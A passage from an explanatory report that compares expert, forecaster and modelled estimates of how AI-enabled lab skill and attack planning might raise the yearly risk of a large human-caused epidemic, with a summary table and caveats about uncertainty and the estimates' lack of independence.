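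Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before and after they learned the results of Hong's laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports their estimates of the probability of a deliberate or accidental outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

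The forecasters also considered a future trial in which AI raised novices' success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent. Their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles. Because these estimates include accidents, they also understate the proportional increase in the risk of a deliberate outbreak. If accidents accounted for half of the original 0.3 percent and AI did not change them, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would have risen nearly fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.55 percent.

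The most explicit model comes from Luca Righetti, who was also a senior author of Hong's trial. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He combined case studies, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare crimes. His model has six parameters:

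- how many people there are at each level of training;
- what share could make a virus in a laboratory;
- how often police or other safeguards would stop them;
- what share would try in a given year;
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

Righetti then assumes that AI enables another 10 percent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people draw up workable attack plans. Without new safeguards, the yearly risk rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. He puts the cost of the increase at about $100 billion a year, which OpenAI's safety framework classes as "severe harm".

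In this scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows only about sevenfold, largely because Righetti thinks newly capable people are less likely to try than trained specialists. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate at which people outside the specialist group make an attempt. Without that doubling, the increase in risk would be roughly half as large on the model's central values. Much of the result therefore depends on a guess about intent, for which there is very little data.

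Righetti's estimates are correspondingly uncertain. His 90 percent intervals run from 0.15 to 13 percent a year for the higher risk and from about 1,200 to 305,000 for expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk at baseline | Yearly risk with the specified AI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
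| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Deliberate or accidental outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Deliberate epidemic by up to five people, more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Same as Righetti | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The last column describes what would follow if AI reached a certain level, which differs from row to row. Hong's trial did not find the gain that Righetti's scenario requires, though a trial of newer models might have a different result.

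These estimates were not made independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted both surveys and helped Righetti with his estimate, and the reviewers saw Righetti's figures before giving their own. In the 2000s, specialists who relied on shared assumptions made the same errors. The estimates still help show which assumptions matter, and Righetti has put his model online so that readers can change its assumptions.

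*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* does not give such precise numbers. It uses the British intelligence services' scale of probability terms to judge whether each part of the risk will rise, but not by how much. It rates AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. It calls an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", because carrying out an attack still involves physical obstacles. All these judgements assume that violent groups can get capable models.

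Experience cannot yet show which of the numerical estimates is closest. If the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic had been 0.3 percent throughout the 35 years START covers, the chance of seeing none would have been 90 percent. With a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, it would still have been 59 percent.
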